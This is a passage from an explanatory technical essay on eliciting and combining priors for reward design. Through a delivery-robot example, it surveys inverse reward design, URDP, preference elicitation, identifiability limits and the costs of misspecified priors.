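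The team should also use ordinary software, rather than the language model, to apply Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models without reasoning don't update probabilities accurately from information in a conversation. Capstick and colleagues found the same on one of the two tasks where they could check it properly. The model can still word the questions and record Anna's answers.

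### Counting how often a term recurs

Anna's list of objectives is probably incomplete, and a language model can suggest more in seconds. The *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, or URDP, also attaches a number to each suggestion. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have one model write 16 draft rewards for the same task. Software compares the terms in these drafts and counts two as the same if their wording or meaning is at least 95% similar. The uncertainty of a term *r* is then

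U(*r*) = 1 − (drafts that contain *r*) / 16

URDP uses the scores to discard near-duplicate drafts before spending computing time on them, and to guide a numerical search for the weights. On 20 simulated robot-hand tasks, robots trained with its rewards succeeded 68% of the time, against 46% for rewards written by human experts and 47% for Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes and revises the reward. When Yang and colleagues removed the uncertainty score, success rates were similar but the search needed more simulations, so the score's main proven benefit is saving computing time.

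The method assumes that a model is more reliable when it repeats itself. Yet Yang and colleagues found that terms scoring above 0.9, which appear in only one draft, were often ones human experts had never used. Removing such terms made training worse in a robot-hand example. A rare term can therefore be a mistake or a good idea that few people have had.

URDP never consults a designer. It judges rewards by success measures that come with the tasks, and the delivery robot has no such measure, because the right balance of delay and near misses is the thing in question. Suppose the team generates 16 drafts for the robot and then asks Anna how likely she is to keep each term after her review. (The figures are invented.)

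| Term | Drafts containing it | URDP uncertainty | Anna's chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Jerky braking | 12 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Noise at night | 3 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Blocked ramps | 1 | 0.94 | 99% |

The score measures how consistently one model includes a term in response to one prompt. If the team adds "wheelchair users live on this route" to the prompt, blocked ramps might appear in all 16 drafts and the term's uncertainty would fall to zero, though nothing about Anna has changed. The score also depends on the similarity threshold, since two differently worded versions of a term may not match. It reflects only whether a term appears, so all 16 drafts could penalise near misses with weights from 5 to 500 and the uncertainty would still be zero.

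The drafts are still useful as a checklist, and the rare terms deserve the most attention because Anna is less likely to have thought of them. She should write her own list before she reads the drafts. A company could also calibrate the frequencies by recording which suggested terms its designers keep. If they have kept 12 of 120 terms that appeared in only one draft, a new such term could start with a 10% chance of having a non-zero weight. Nobody seems to have tried this with designers.

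### Whose prior is it?

The main advantages of these methods are low cost and breadth. A model can answer as many questions as a team wants to ask, and its training data covers far more pavements than Anna has walked on. Most teams will never run a full elicitation, so the alternative to a model's prior may be a guess of 60. Usual preferences are also a strong starting point. Assuming average tastes worked better than using a trained interviewer in Bose and colleagues' tests, and Su and colleagues found that the most common answer was at least as good as an hour's interview.

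But those averages came from people's recorded answers or from simulated profiles. A language model's prior comes from text, and people don't always write most about what they care about most. For example, they write far more about collisions than about a robot humming under a bedroom window. When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, the models defaulted to weights of about zero. When they kept the names but shuffled the descriptions, the prior barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. A model's figure for *w* might likewise reflect the usual meaning of "near miss" rather than Anna's written definition.

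Comparing the prior with other evidence may not reveal a bias. Zou and Liu warn that a biased prior passes such checks when the data are biased in the same direction. If a language model also wrote the draft reward, its prior for *w* will probably agree with the draft, but that agreement is very weak evidence that the prior is correct.

The team can test whether a model's prior describes the team's own designers. It gives the model notes from the interviews with Anna, Ben and Carla, with their figures for *w* removed, and asks it to predict each person's rate. Their own medians are 60, 120 and 30. If the model returns nearly the same distribution for all three, that distribution describes a typical designer, and the team should use it only as a starting point for someone it hasn't yet interviewed.

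## Treating the draft reward as evidence about the objective

Anna gave the team some evidence about *w* before anyone interviewed her. She wrote 60, tried the robot on a few streets, watched what it did and didn't change the number. A team can try to infer her uncertainty from that record alone.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this by treating the reward a designer writes as an observation about what she wants. It compares interpreting that reward to understanding ordinary speech. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" usually means that not all of them are, because she could have said "all". Anna's 60 is similarly informative because she could have written 20 or 180, but only if those numbers would have made the robot behave differently on the streets she tried.

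### From one draft to a distribution

The method assumes that designers tend to write drafts that lead to good behaviour, judged by their true objective, in the place where they try them out. Let V(*d*, *w*) be the value, if the true rate is *w*, of what a robot trained on draft *d* does on the trial streets. The probability that the designer writes *d* is

P(*d* | *w*) = exp(β × V(*d*, *w*)) / Z(*w*)

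where Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every draft she might have written. The parameter β represents her competence at writing rewards. If β is zero, she picks drafts at random, and as β grows she becomes more and more likely to pick one of the best. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior on *w*.

Suppose Anna could only have written 20, 60 or 180, and tried the robot on one street, where a shortcut saves 40 seconds and causes one near miss. A robot trained on 20 takes the shortcut, while robots trained on 60 or 180 go round. Compared with going round, the shortcut is worth 40 − *w* seconds, so the probability that she writes 60 is

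1 / (2 + exp(β × (40 − *w*)))

The table uses two values of β. When one of two drafts would waste 20 seconds, a designer with a β of 0.05 picks it 27% of the time, and a designer with a β of 0.2 picks it 2% of the time. The last two rows add a trial of the school-gate shortcut, which saves 90 seconds.

| Where she tried the draft of 60 | β | *w* = 20 | *w* = 60 | *w* = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
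| Nowhere (her prior) | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40-second shortcut | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 40-second shortcut | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Both shortcuts | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Both shortcuts | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In the third row, the draft almost rules out 20, because a competent designer who wanted 20 would not have written a number that sends the robot the long way round. Rates of 60 and 180 both favour going round, so the draft leaves the odds between them at about two to one, as in the prior. The school-gate shortcut separates them, because a designer who wanted 180 would have seen the robot take a shortcut she disliked.

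Z(*w*) has only three terms here. A real reward function has many weights that can take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many drafts. To calculate each draft's contribution, the team has to work out how a robot trained on it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up the contributions of only a random sample of drafts. The second replaces the sum over drafts with a sum over all the trips the robot could make, and raises that sum to the power β.

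The second approximation gives β a more intuitive meaning, as a number of imagined expert demonstrations. The team trains a robot on the draft, pretends that an expert has demonstrated the same behaviour β times, and applies the usual method for learning a reward from demonstrations. Suppose that a robot trained on 60 goes round the 40-second shortcut 70% of the time, and that robots trained on 20 and 180 do so 30% and 95% of the time. One imagined demonstration raises the probability of 60 from 50% to 58%, and ten raise it to 96%. Since nobody gave these demonstrations, setting β too high makes the team more confident in the draft than its evidence justifies.

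### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer writes her reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also has lava on 5% of its squares. The designer would want the robot to avoid lava, but she didn't think to mention it. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot drove into lava.

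A robot that followed the draft reward exactly drove into lava more often than one that inferred a distribution over rewards and planned for the worst of them. The second robot also did better in a version with two sensors whose readings matched on the training map but differed on lava, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. The draft would have worked equally well with either sensor, so the robot had no reason to trust one over the other and headed for a target that both identified.

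In a harder version, the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy readings for each square. The inferring robot still avoided lava when the draft scored those readings directly. Both robots did worse when the draft relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The inferring robot's inference was harder because it had to work from terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

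The experiment shows that the calculation can work, but it involved no human designers. The researchers chose the draft rewards themselves, at random in the simpler versions. Lava was also the only unfamiliar thing on the test map, so the robot faced no penalty for avoiding anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

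### Where the prior decides

The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava never affects V and cancels out of the likelihood. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives a more everyday example. Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first draft considers only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she stops. She has forgotten about overnight flights, but nothing in her trial could have reminded her. Any penalty for them that keeps the $7 flight first fits her draft equally well.

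An elicited prior is most useful for the weights on features missing from the trial. Mindermann and colleagues instead let every weight range from −9 to 9, with all values equally likely. The average weight is then zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward ignores the missing features, just as it would if it were following the draft literally. In Lavaland, the robot avoided lava because it planned for the worst case rather than for the average.

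Suppose Anna tried her robot only in the daytime. Her draft and trials contain no information about noise at night, but in an interview she said there was a 90% chance she would keep a term for it. With that prior, the average weight on noise is negative, so the robot can take quieter streets without treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

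The calculation also assumes that Anna watched the robot. Marklund and colleagues, in their model of misspecified rewards, assume that the draft is independent of the environment given the true reward. That seems right for a designer who wrote 60 at her desk and never ran it. In her case, the team would be wrong to infer anything about *w* from the trial streets. The interviewer can find out which case applies by asking Anna what she watched, and whether she would have changed the number if the robot had gone the other way.

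### Eliciting beta

Researchers usually set β by assumption, according to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on software for collecting several kinds of human feedback. The draft reveals little about the designer's competence. In the example with one street, the overall probability that Anna writes 60 is 0.39 if β is 0.05 and 0.38 if it is 0.2. The value of β therefore has to come from the prior too, and it matters, because raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the probability that *w* = 20 from 14% to 1%.

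One solution is to measure it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which people receive a known reward function and give feedback as if it were their own. The researchers then choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. The team could do the same with drafts by showing Anna videos of a robot trained on a hidden reward, asking her to write a reward that reproduces the behaviour, and measuring how much value her attempts lose. This would measure her skill at turning a known goal into numbers, but she may be worse at it when she hasn't worked out the goal.

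Asking her is cheaper. β is a latent variable, so the interviewer should ask about something observable: "If two drafts differed by 20 seconds a trip, how often would you end up with the worse one?" If she says one time in four, the odds are three to one, and

β = ln(3) / 20 ≈ 0.055

If she says one time in fifty, β is about 0.19. Designers are probably overconfident about this too, so the team should compare her answer with their record on earlier projects. The team can also keep several values of β, assign each a probability, and average over them.

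### Several drafts, and questions about drafts

Two extensions from 2018 and one from 2021 obtain more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common objective from all of them. Thirty people designed rewards for five small grid worlds, and 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the value lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments.

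In the grid worlds, treating a single joint draft as evidence also worked better than following it literally, though separate drafts worked better still. This supports inverse reward design with real people, but the participants' task was easier than Anna's because they didn't have to decide what they wanted. The researchers showed them the behaviour that the true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it.

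Ratner and colleagues also found that in the easiest environments, where many different rewards produce the desired route, people finish quickly but the inferred objective does worse elsewhere. An empty pavement is such an environment for the delivery robot, because every value of *w* gives the same trip. The method also assumes that all the drafts reflect a single objective. If Anna writes 60 for ordinary pavements and 150 for the school gate, the team would treat these as two noisy reports of the same *w*. But she may think that near misses with children are worse, in which case the reward needs another term.

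Mindermann and colleagues address the problem of overnight flights by having the designer choose between candidate rewards. One question offers Alice two rewards that ignore layovers, one that would book an $8 daytime flight and one that would book a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither, but choosing the first shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Her favorite flight could not have shown this. In simulations, after about five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better results than asking for the best reward from the full set.

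All the designers in these tests were simulated, and the researchers generated the designers' mistakes with the same formula and the same β that the learner used. Real designers won't match the learner's assumptions so closely. The questions also can't help with a feature that is absent from the trial environment. If the environment has no lava, for example, no candidate reward can make the robot avoid lava there.

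In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) present software that follows each draft reward by proposing the new environment expected to reduce uncertainty about the objective the most. The designer then revises the draft to work there. They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into the left lane. The experts went through four rounds with each of three ways of choosing environments: the software's proposals, the most crowded roads, and random selection.

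The researchers counted seven kinds of bad behaviour, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the software's proposals led to the fewest. Many of the proposed roads were not crowded. On one with only two other cars, the current draft reward made the car crash. In some of the cases the experts rated most troubling, the car showed none of the seven behaviours because it narrowly avoided a collision.

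This was a small study of colleagues, and the count depends on what the researchers considered bad driving, which may differ from what each expert intended. Still, it suggests that the team could easily improve Anna's six-week review by choosing footage of streets where the likely values of *w* lead to different routes.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

More recent work provides better questions and better checks, though most of it produces a single reward function where a learner needs a distribution. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the alignment score from their studies of practitioners. If neither the person's ranking of trips nor the reward's contains ties, it equals

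(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

In their example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

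Rescaling the reward doesn't change the score, so arbitrary units aren't a problem. The score also takes few trips to compute. In the task with the hungry and thirsty agent, scores from 12 well-chosen runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200. But the score can't measure how certain the designer should be. If Anna ranks the two routes at each of the robot's two shortcuts, every *w* between 40 and 90 gets the same perfect score, so the team should report that whole range.

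A reward function can also be learned directly from the rankings. Muslimani and colleagues did this in 2026, partly because practitioners still adjusted their weights 44 times on average when they could see the score, compared with 50 when they couldn't. With the learned weights, the simulated moon lander landed on its pad 70% of the time, about as good a result as people got when they could see the score. Learning the weights took 148 comparisons by one of the researchers.

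The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which asks for preferences between hypothetical outcomes, can fill the gap that inverse reward design leaves. The interviewer can ask whether Anna would accept ten minutes of humming under a bedroom window to save two minutes of delay, even without a noisy street at night. In a simulated insulin task, a language model answered such questions using a realistic description of the goal. The resulting reward had an alignment score of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a model wrote the reward directly from the same description. In a traffic task, however, the preference method lowered the score from 0.27 to about zero.

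No person answered any of these questions. When the researchers simulated a person's answers from a known reward, they used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones, far more than Anna could give in an interview. They also leave open whether people can sensibly compare outcomes that may be physically impossible.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start earlier, with the list of objectives. Following the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, they have the designer ask why each objective matters until she reaches one that matters for its own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time. She then finds something measurable for each objective and draws a causal diagram of the measured quantities. An algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything she cares about, which should reduce double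 counting.

For the weights, Shi and Knox choose hypothetical comparisons that each cut the range of possible values roughly in half. If *w* could be anywhere from 0 to 640 seconds, six answers leave a range only 10 seconds wide. But the method assumes that every answer is correct and never returns to a value it has ruled out. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 47% chance that the final range excludes Anna's true rate. Shi and Knox report no experiment, and they present never asking the same question twice as an advantage. A team that wants a calibrated prior should repeat some questions and use each answer to adjust the probabilities of the possible values, without ruling any out.

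### Asking or inferring

Inferring the objective from a draft reward takes little of the designer's time and doesn't rely on her self-knowledge, but it does require a model of her mistakes. The formula assumes that her mistakes are independent, and that a mistake is less likely the more value it would lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

Designers often make the same large mistake. In Booth and colleagues' study, many forgot that rewards add up over time. Suppose Anna also forgets this and gives the robot a point for every second it spends giving way, and the robot wastes 600 seconds at a crossing. With a β of 0.05, the formula makes a draft like this about ten trillion times less likely than one that wastes no time, so the inferred objective would be for the robot to stand there. Anna would have corrected the draft if she had watched the robot, so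 the method is safest for behaviour she has seen.

The team can add a known bias to the model. If earlier designers' final rates were typically double their drafts, Anna's 60 is evidence for a rate of about 120. The team can use the scatter in those records to set the width of the likelihood. The team needs records from enough designers to distinguish bias from chance.

The choice of error model matters even when there is plenty of data. For a racing game, Muslimani and colleagues used two methods to learn the reward weight for progress around the track from 1,429 comparisons. The standard method, which penalises confident errors without limit, gave a weight of 0.5. Their own method, which limits the influence of any one comparison, gave 7.0, and the resulting cars were about seven seconds a lap faster. The preferred option in each comparison was the one with the shorter lap time, so changes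 of mind did not cause the difference.

A wrong model can also make the result overconfident. When Mindermann and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features and it wasn't, the learner became fairly certain of its answer but performed badly in new environments. These studies measured regret, bad behaviour or remaining uncertainty, not how often the true objective fell inside a stated range, so a team should score an inferred range against later verdicts just as it would score Anna's own.

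Asking designers requires no formula linking drafts to objectives, and it can cover things that no trial included. But it relies on introspection, and the experts in Cooke's studies, who were answering questions of fact, mostly gave ranges that were too narrow. The two approaches fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. If the team estimates a *w* near 60 from the draft and 150 from the interview, at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

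### Counting each piece of evidence once

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides a common framework for combining the two. It treats drafts, demonstrations, comparisons and switching the robot off as choices a person makes, more or less well, according to a single reward. Each kind of evidence gets its own likelihood. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same framework for six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the errors in different pieces of evidence are independent given the true objective.

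Anna's draft and her interview answers don't meet this condition. She wrote 60 in the draft, and her median in the interview several weeks later was also 60, perhaps partly because she remembered the draft. Her 90% range in the interview was 15 to 240 seconds. Treating the draft as a separate reading of 60 with the same spread shrinks the range to about 23 to 160, although she may have had only one opinion all along. If the errors in the two readings have a correlation of 0.8, the correct range is about 16 to 223, hardly narrower than the range from the interview alone.

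Successive drafts can cause the same problem. In one version of He and Dragan's method, each new draft has to work in every environment so far, and the calculation treats it as independent of the earlier drafts. The first environment therefore counts again in every round. Suppose Anna keeps 60 for four rounds and the robot's behaviour on the first street never changes. With a β of 0.05, counting that street four times lowers the probability of *w* = 20 from 14% to 2%, although she made the decision only once. In the other version, each draft applies only to the new environment, which avoids recounting the old street. The drafts are still related, though, if she copies the 60 from one to the next.

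The cleanest solution is to interview the designer before she writes anything. Her answers then form the prior, and the draft and its trials are later evidence. The draft still isn't fully independent of her answers, because she may write a number to match what she told the interviewer. The team should therefore keep β low unless she changed the draft after watching the robot.

If the draft already exists, as Anna's does, the team can start from the distribution of rates that earlier designers settled on and update it on her draft and the streets she tried. It should then use her interview range for *w* to check the result, not multiply it in. The draft gives no evidence about noise, blocked ramps or anything else that her trials couldn't reveal, so the team can use her interview answers on those in full. Running the inference first also shows the interviewer which weights to focus on, since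 Anna's answers are still needed for any weight whose distribution hasn't changed.

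## How the prior changes what the system learns from feedback

Suppose Anna starts her review with the prior from her interview, which has a median of 60 seconds and a 90% range of 15 to 240 seconds. After each batch of footage, she states the rate it suggests to her. She will eventually endorse a rate of 200 seconds, and her answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, so they are typically off by a factor of about two.

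Compare her with a more confident designer whose median is also 60 but whose log-scale spread is 0.2 instead of 0.84. The second designer's 90% range is 43 to 83 seconds. After *n* answers that average 200 on the log scale, the learner's estimate is

60 × (200/60)^(*n* / (*n* + *k*)), where *k* = (0.8 / prior spread)²

The number *k* is how many answers the prior is worth. It is 0.9 for Anna and 16 for the confident designer.

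| Answers | Estimate from Anna's prior | Estimate from the narrow prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 113 | 64 |
| 3 | 151 | 73 |
| 9 | 179 | 93 |
| 30 | 193 | 132 |
| 100 | 198 | 169 |

The robot should stop taking the school-gate shortcut once its estimate of *w* passes 90. If it uses the median as its estimate, this takes one answer on average with Anna's prior and nine with the narrow prior. With the narrow prior, a robot that used the mean would change its route one answer sooner. Anna's first answer may be low, so it lifts the estimate from her prior past 90 about 70% of the time.

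The narrow prior also makes the learner overconfident while it is still learning. After nine answers, its 90% range is 71 to 120 seconds, and the range doesn't include 200 seconds until after about 200 answers.

### When more feedback doesn't help

The narrow prior gives rates of 200 or more a probability of about one in a billion, which is still enough for the learner to reach those rates eventually. If the team had cut the prior off at 150, the learner would concentrate its probability just below 150 and keep it there. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) shows something similar in simulations where the reward formulas the learner considered did not include the true one. The learner settled on the best of the wrong formulas, and its average loss per decision never shrank.

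Feedback also can't correct a prior when two objectives predict the same answers. Suppose every night delivery both hums under a bedroom window and shines a light into it. Anna's prior for the hum is 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and her prior for the light is 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 10. Her verdicts eventually show that the hum and light together total 100 seconds, 40 more than she expected. Bayes' rule divides the extra 40 in proportion to the two variances, so the hum rises to 72 and the light to 28. With the standard deviations swapped, they would be 48 and 52. No number of further verdicts on night deliveries would change the split, but the split will matter when somebody fits a quieter motor, because that reduces only the hum.

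*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of feedback cannot determine about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. One recurring ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting. The robot's reward for metres gained towards the door is an example.

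| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs in a known, random way | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole trips, with known random errors | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and anything the robot can't reach |
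| Comparisons of any pieces of trips, with known random errors | Only events that can't happen |
| Comparisons of any pieces of trips, without errors | The overall scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

Comparisons reveal more when they include some errors. If Anna always picks the slow trip over a shortcut that saves 90 seconds, the learner finds out only that *w* is above 90. If she picks it 70% of the time, the learner can also work out how far above, but only if it knows β, which again measures how reliably she picks the better option. In the usual model, the log-odds of her choosing the slow trip equal β × (*w* − 90), so her 70% implies a *w* of 107 if β is 0.05 and 175 if β is 0.01.

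Many of these gaps are harmless if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so a learner can leave it unresolved. Error-free comparisons are riskier when outcomes are uncertain, because they reveal only a ranking. Someone who ranks a safe drive above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, could be scoring them 10, 0 and −50, or 10, 0 and −5,000. Only the first set of scores favours a drive with a 10% chance of a crash over staying parked.

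Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in training can become serious in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the reward can depend on an action's outcome, a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary wherever actions have different consequences than they did in training. More varied feedback can reduce this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that watching the same person in two suitably different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a few. Both results assume that the learner has the right model of the person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people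 who don't discount the future exponentially, as many seem not to. Two rewards can produce identical behaviour in such people but require different policies from a robot that does discount exponentially.

Mixing several people's answers creates another gap. Suppose half of a team ranks three routes A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The team then splits evenly on every pair of routes. So does a second team in which half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Pairwise answers that don't record who gave them can't distinguish the two teams, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first team and the favourite of half the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, in general, recovering such a mix of preferences requires rankings of three or more options.

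As with the draft reward, the system's beliefs still depend on the prior wherever the feedback gives no information about the weights. The team can find these gaps in advance by simulating a large amount of feedback and checking which weights' distributions are still as wide as they were in the prior.

### What a good prior saves

A prior can reduce the number of questions by ruling out unlikely objectives at the start. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* reports that assumptions about the structure of the reward halved the feedback needed in early experiments. In *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) give a formula in which the number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the uncertainty that the prior leaves. In their example of choosing among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug, a model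 of how the body clears the drug can remove at most 37% of the uncertainty about which dose is best. If it removes that much, a learner without the model would need about 1.6 times as many treatment cycles. In their simulation, the learner without the model lost 1.85 times as much value as the learner with it.

The prior also affects which questions the learner asks. A learner that picks the question with the largest expected information gain will ask about whatever the prior leaves uncertain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to find these uncertain features from demonstrations. If a person always keeps the robot arm about the same distance from the stove, she probably cares about that distance. If her distance from bystanders varies a lot, she may not have been paying attention to it, so the robot should ask.

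Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build a prior from this diagnosis. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, is flat for the poorly taught ones, and puts the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Without this step, the robot uses its first questions to correct what it learned from careless demonstrations. In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the new prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when questions were few. In a study with real users, the prior and a short message about which features to look at each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together.

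The same mechanism can hide a mistake in the prior. Under Anna's rough three-rate prior, asking about the 90-second shortcut gains 0.30 bits. If the prior instead puts 0.96 on a rate of 60 and 0.02 on each of the other two, it gains only 0.03 bits. The learner will ask about noise or ramps first, and Anna may never get the question that would show her prior was wrong. Merker and colleagues' method has this weakness for any feature that its language model judges irrelevant. A team can protect itself by reserving some questions, perhaps one in five, for weights whose prior is concentrated on one value.

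Choosing questions well can reduce the number needed by as much as the prior does. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 questions to predict preferences with 10% error when it chose them at random, 563 when it chose them by information gain, and 413 when it used a method that looked ahead. Even 413 is far more than Anna could answer in an interview, so real teams will depend on their priors more than these simulations did.

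### The cost of acting on a wrong prior

The robot also makes deliveries while it learns, so a wrong prior costs something before feedback corrects it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, limit this cost for Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one candidate objective from its posterior before each decision and acts as though it were true. Compared with a learner that has the right prior, it loses at most

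2 × *H*² × ε × *B*

Here *H* is the number of decisions, and *B* is the largest difference in value between the best and worst options in any one decision. The distance between the two priors, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The right prior is the distribution that objectives actually come from, such as the rates a company's designers eventually settle on, and the loss is an average over that distribution.

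The formula has a fairly simple derivation. At each decision, a learner with the wrong prior chooses differently from one with the correct prior with an average probability of at most 2ε. Over *H* decisions, the probability that their choices ever differ is therefore at most 2*H*ε. If they do differ, the learner with the wrong prior loses at most *H* × *B*.

For ten deliveries and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 2*B*, the loss from getting two deliveries as wrong as possible. For a thousand deliveries, it is 20,000*B*, which is useless because the total loss can't exceed 1,000*B*. The limit is also useless for large errors. Anna's prior and the narrow one are about 0.6 apart, so the limit exceeds the worst possible loss from the first delivery. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the square of *H* is unavoidable in the worst case, but that case has far more options than decisions, so a robot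 choosing between two routes is unlikely to face it.

They also ran an experiment in which a learner had ten tries at choosing among six options with correlated values. The learner did almost as well as one with the correct prior when it had estimated both the averages and the correlations from earlier rounds, but its performance levelled off well below that when it had estimated only the averages. This is a reason to ask Anna how her rates for near misses and blocked ramps are connected.

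*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) limits the extra loss per decision to at most √(*A* × *D* / 2), where *A* is the number of options, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prior in use from the right one. The limit on the total extra loss therefore grows in proportion to *H* instead of its square. But the loss per decision need not shrink over time, because a learner that has wrongly ruled out an option never tries it and so never discovers the mistake.

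Unlike ε, *D* depends on the direction of the error. It is 6.9 if the team uses a spread of 0.2 when Anna's 0.84 is right, but 0.96 if the team uses 0.84 when 0.2 is right. Both values are too large for the formula to guarantee much, but the difference between them suggests that a team in doubt should choose the wider prior.

A prior can be wrong without doing harm if it still ranks the options correctly. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) tested this with a learner that started with old data and a limit on how wrong that data could be. When the old data underrated the best option, but the learner's upper limit for that option's value was still above the value of the second-best, the learner did better than one with no prior. When the upper limit fell below the second-best option's value, the learner chose the second-best option almost every time and its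 losses kept growing. The upper end of Anna's range therefore matters more than her median. A median of 60 does little harm if her range extends well above 90.

Shufaro and colleagues calculate the minimum loss from starting with a prior that is confident and wrong. If the prior puts 80% on the wrong one of eight doses, identifying the right one with 99% confidence involves at least as much loss as about 30 treatments at a slightly wrong dose. The same formula gives about 20 for a prior with no favourite, so the wrong prior adds only about ten. If the prior puts 99% on the wrong dose, the total rises to about 40. The loss grows slowly with confidence in the wrong dose, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth and the learner keeps trying alternatives.

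### A wrong model of how people answer

The learner uses the prior only once, but it uses its model of how Anna answers each time she gives an answer. Suppose she still anchors on her old draft of 60, so her answers centre on 100 even though she would endorse 200 after enough reflection. If the learner starts from her original wide prior and assumes that her answers are unbiased, its 90% range after 100 answers will be 87 to 113, and more answers will narrow that range further around the wrong number.

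*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulation that people's irrationality did much less damage than assuming the wrong kind of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the other.

Theorists disagree about how much errors in the model of human behaviour distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove something similar, but their proof relies on an invented person who behaves oddly at exactly the moments the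 learner observes. They also prove that if people respond smoothly to rewards, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, responding smoothly means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. In their tests with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the reward.

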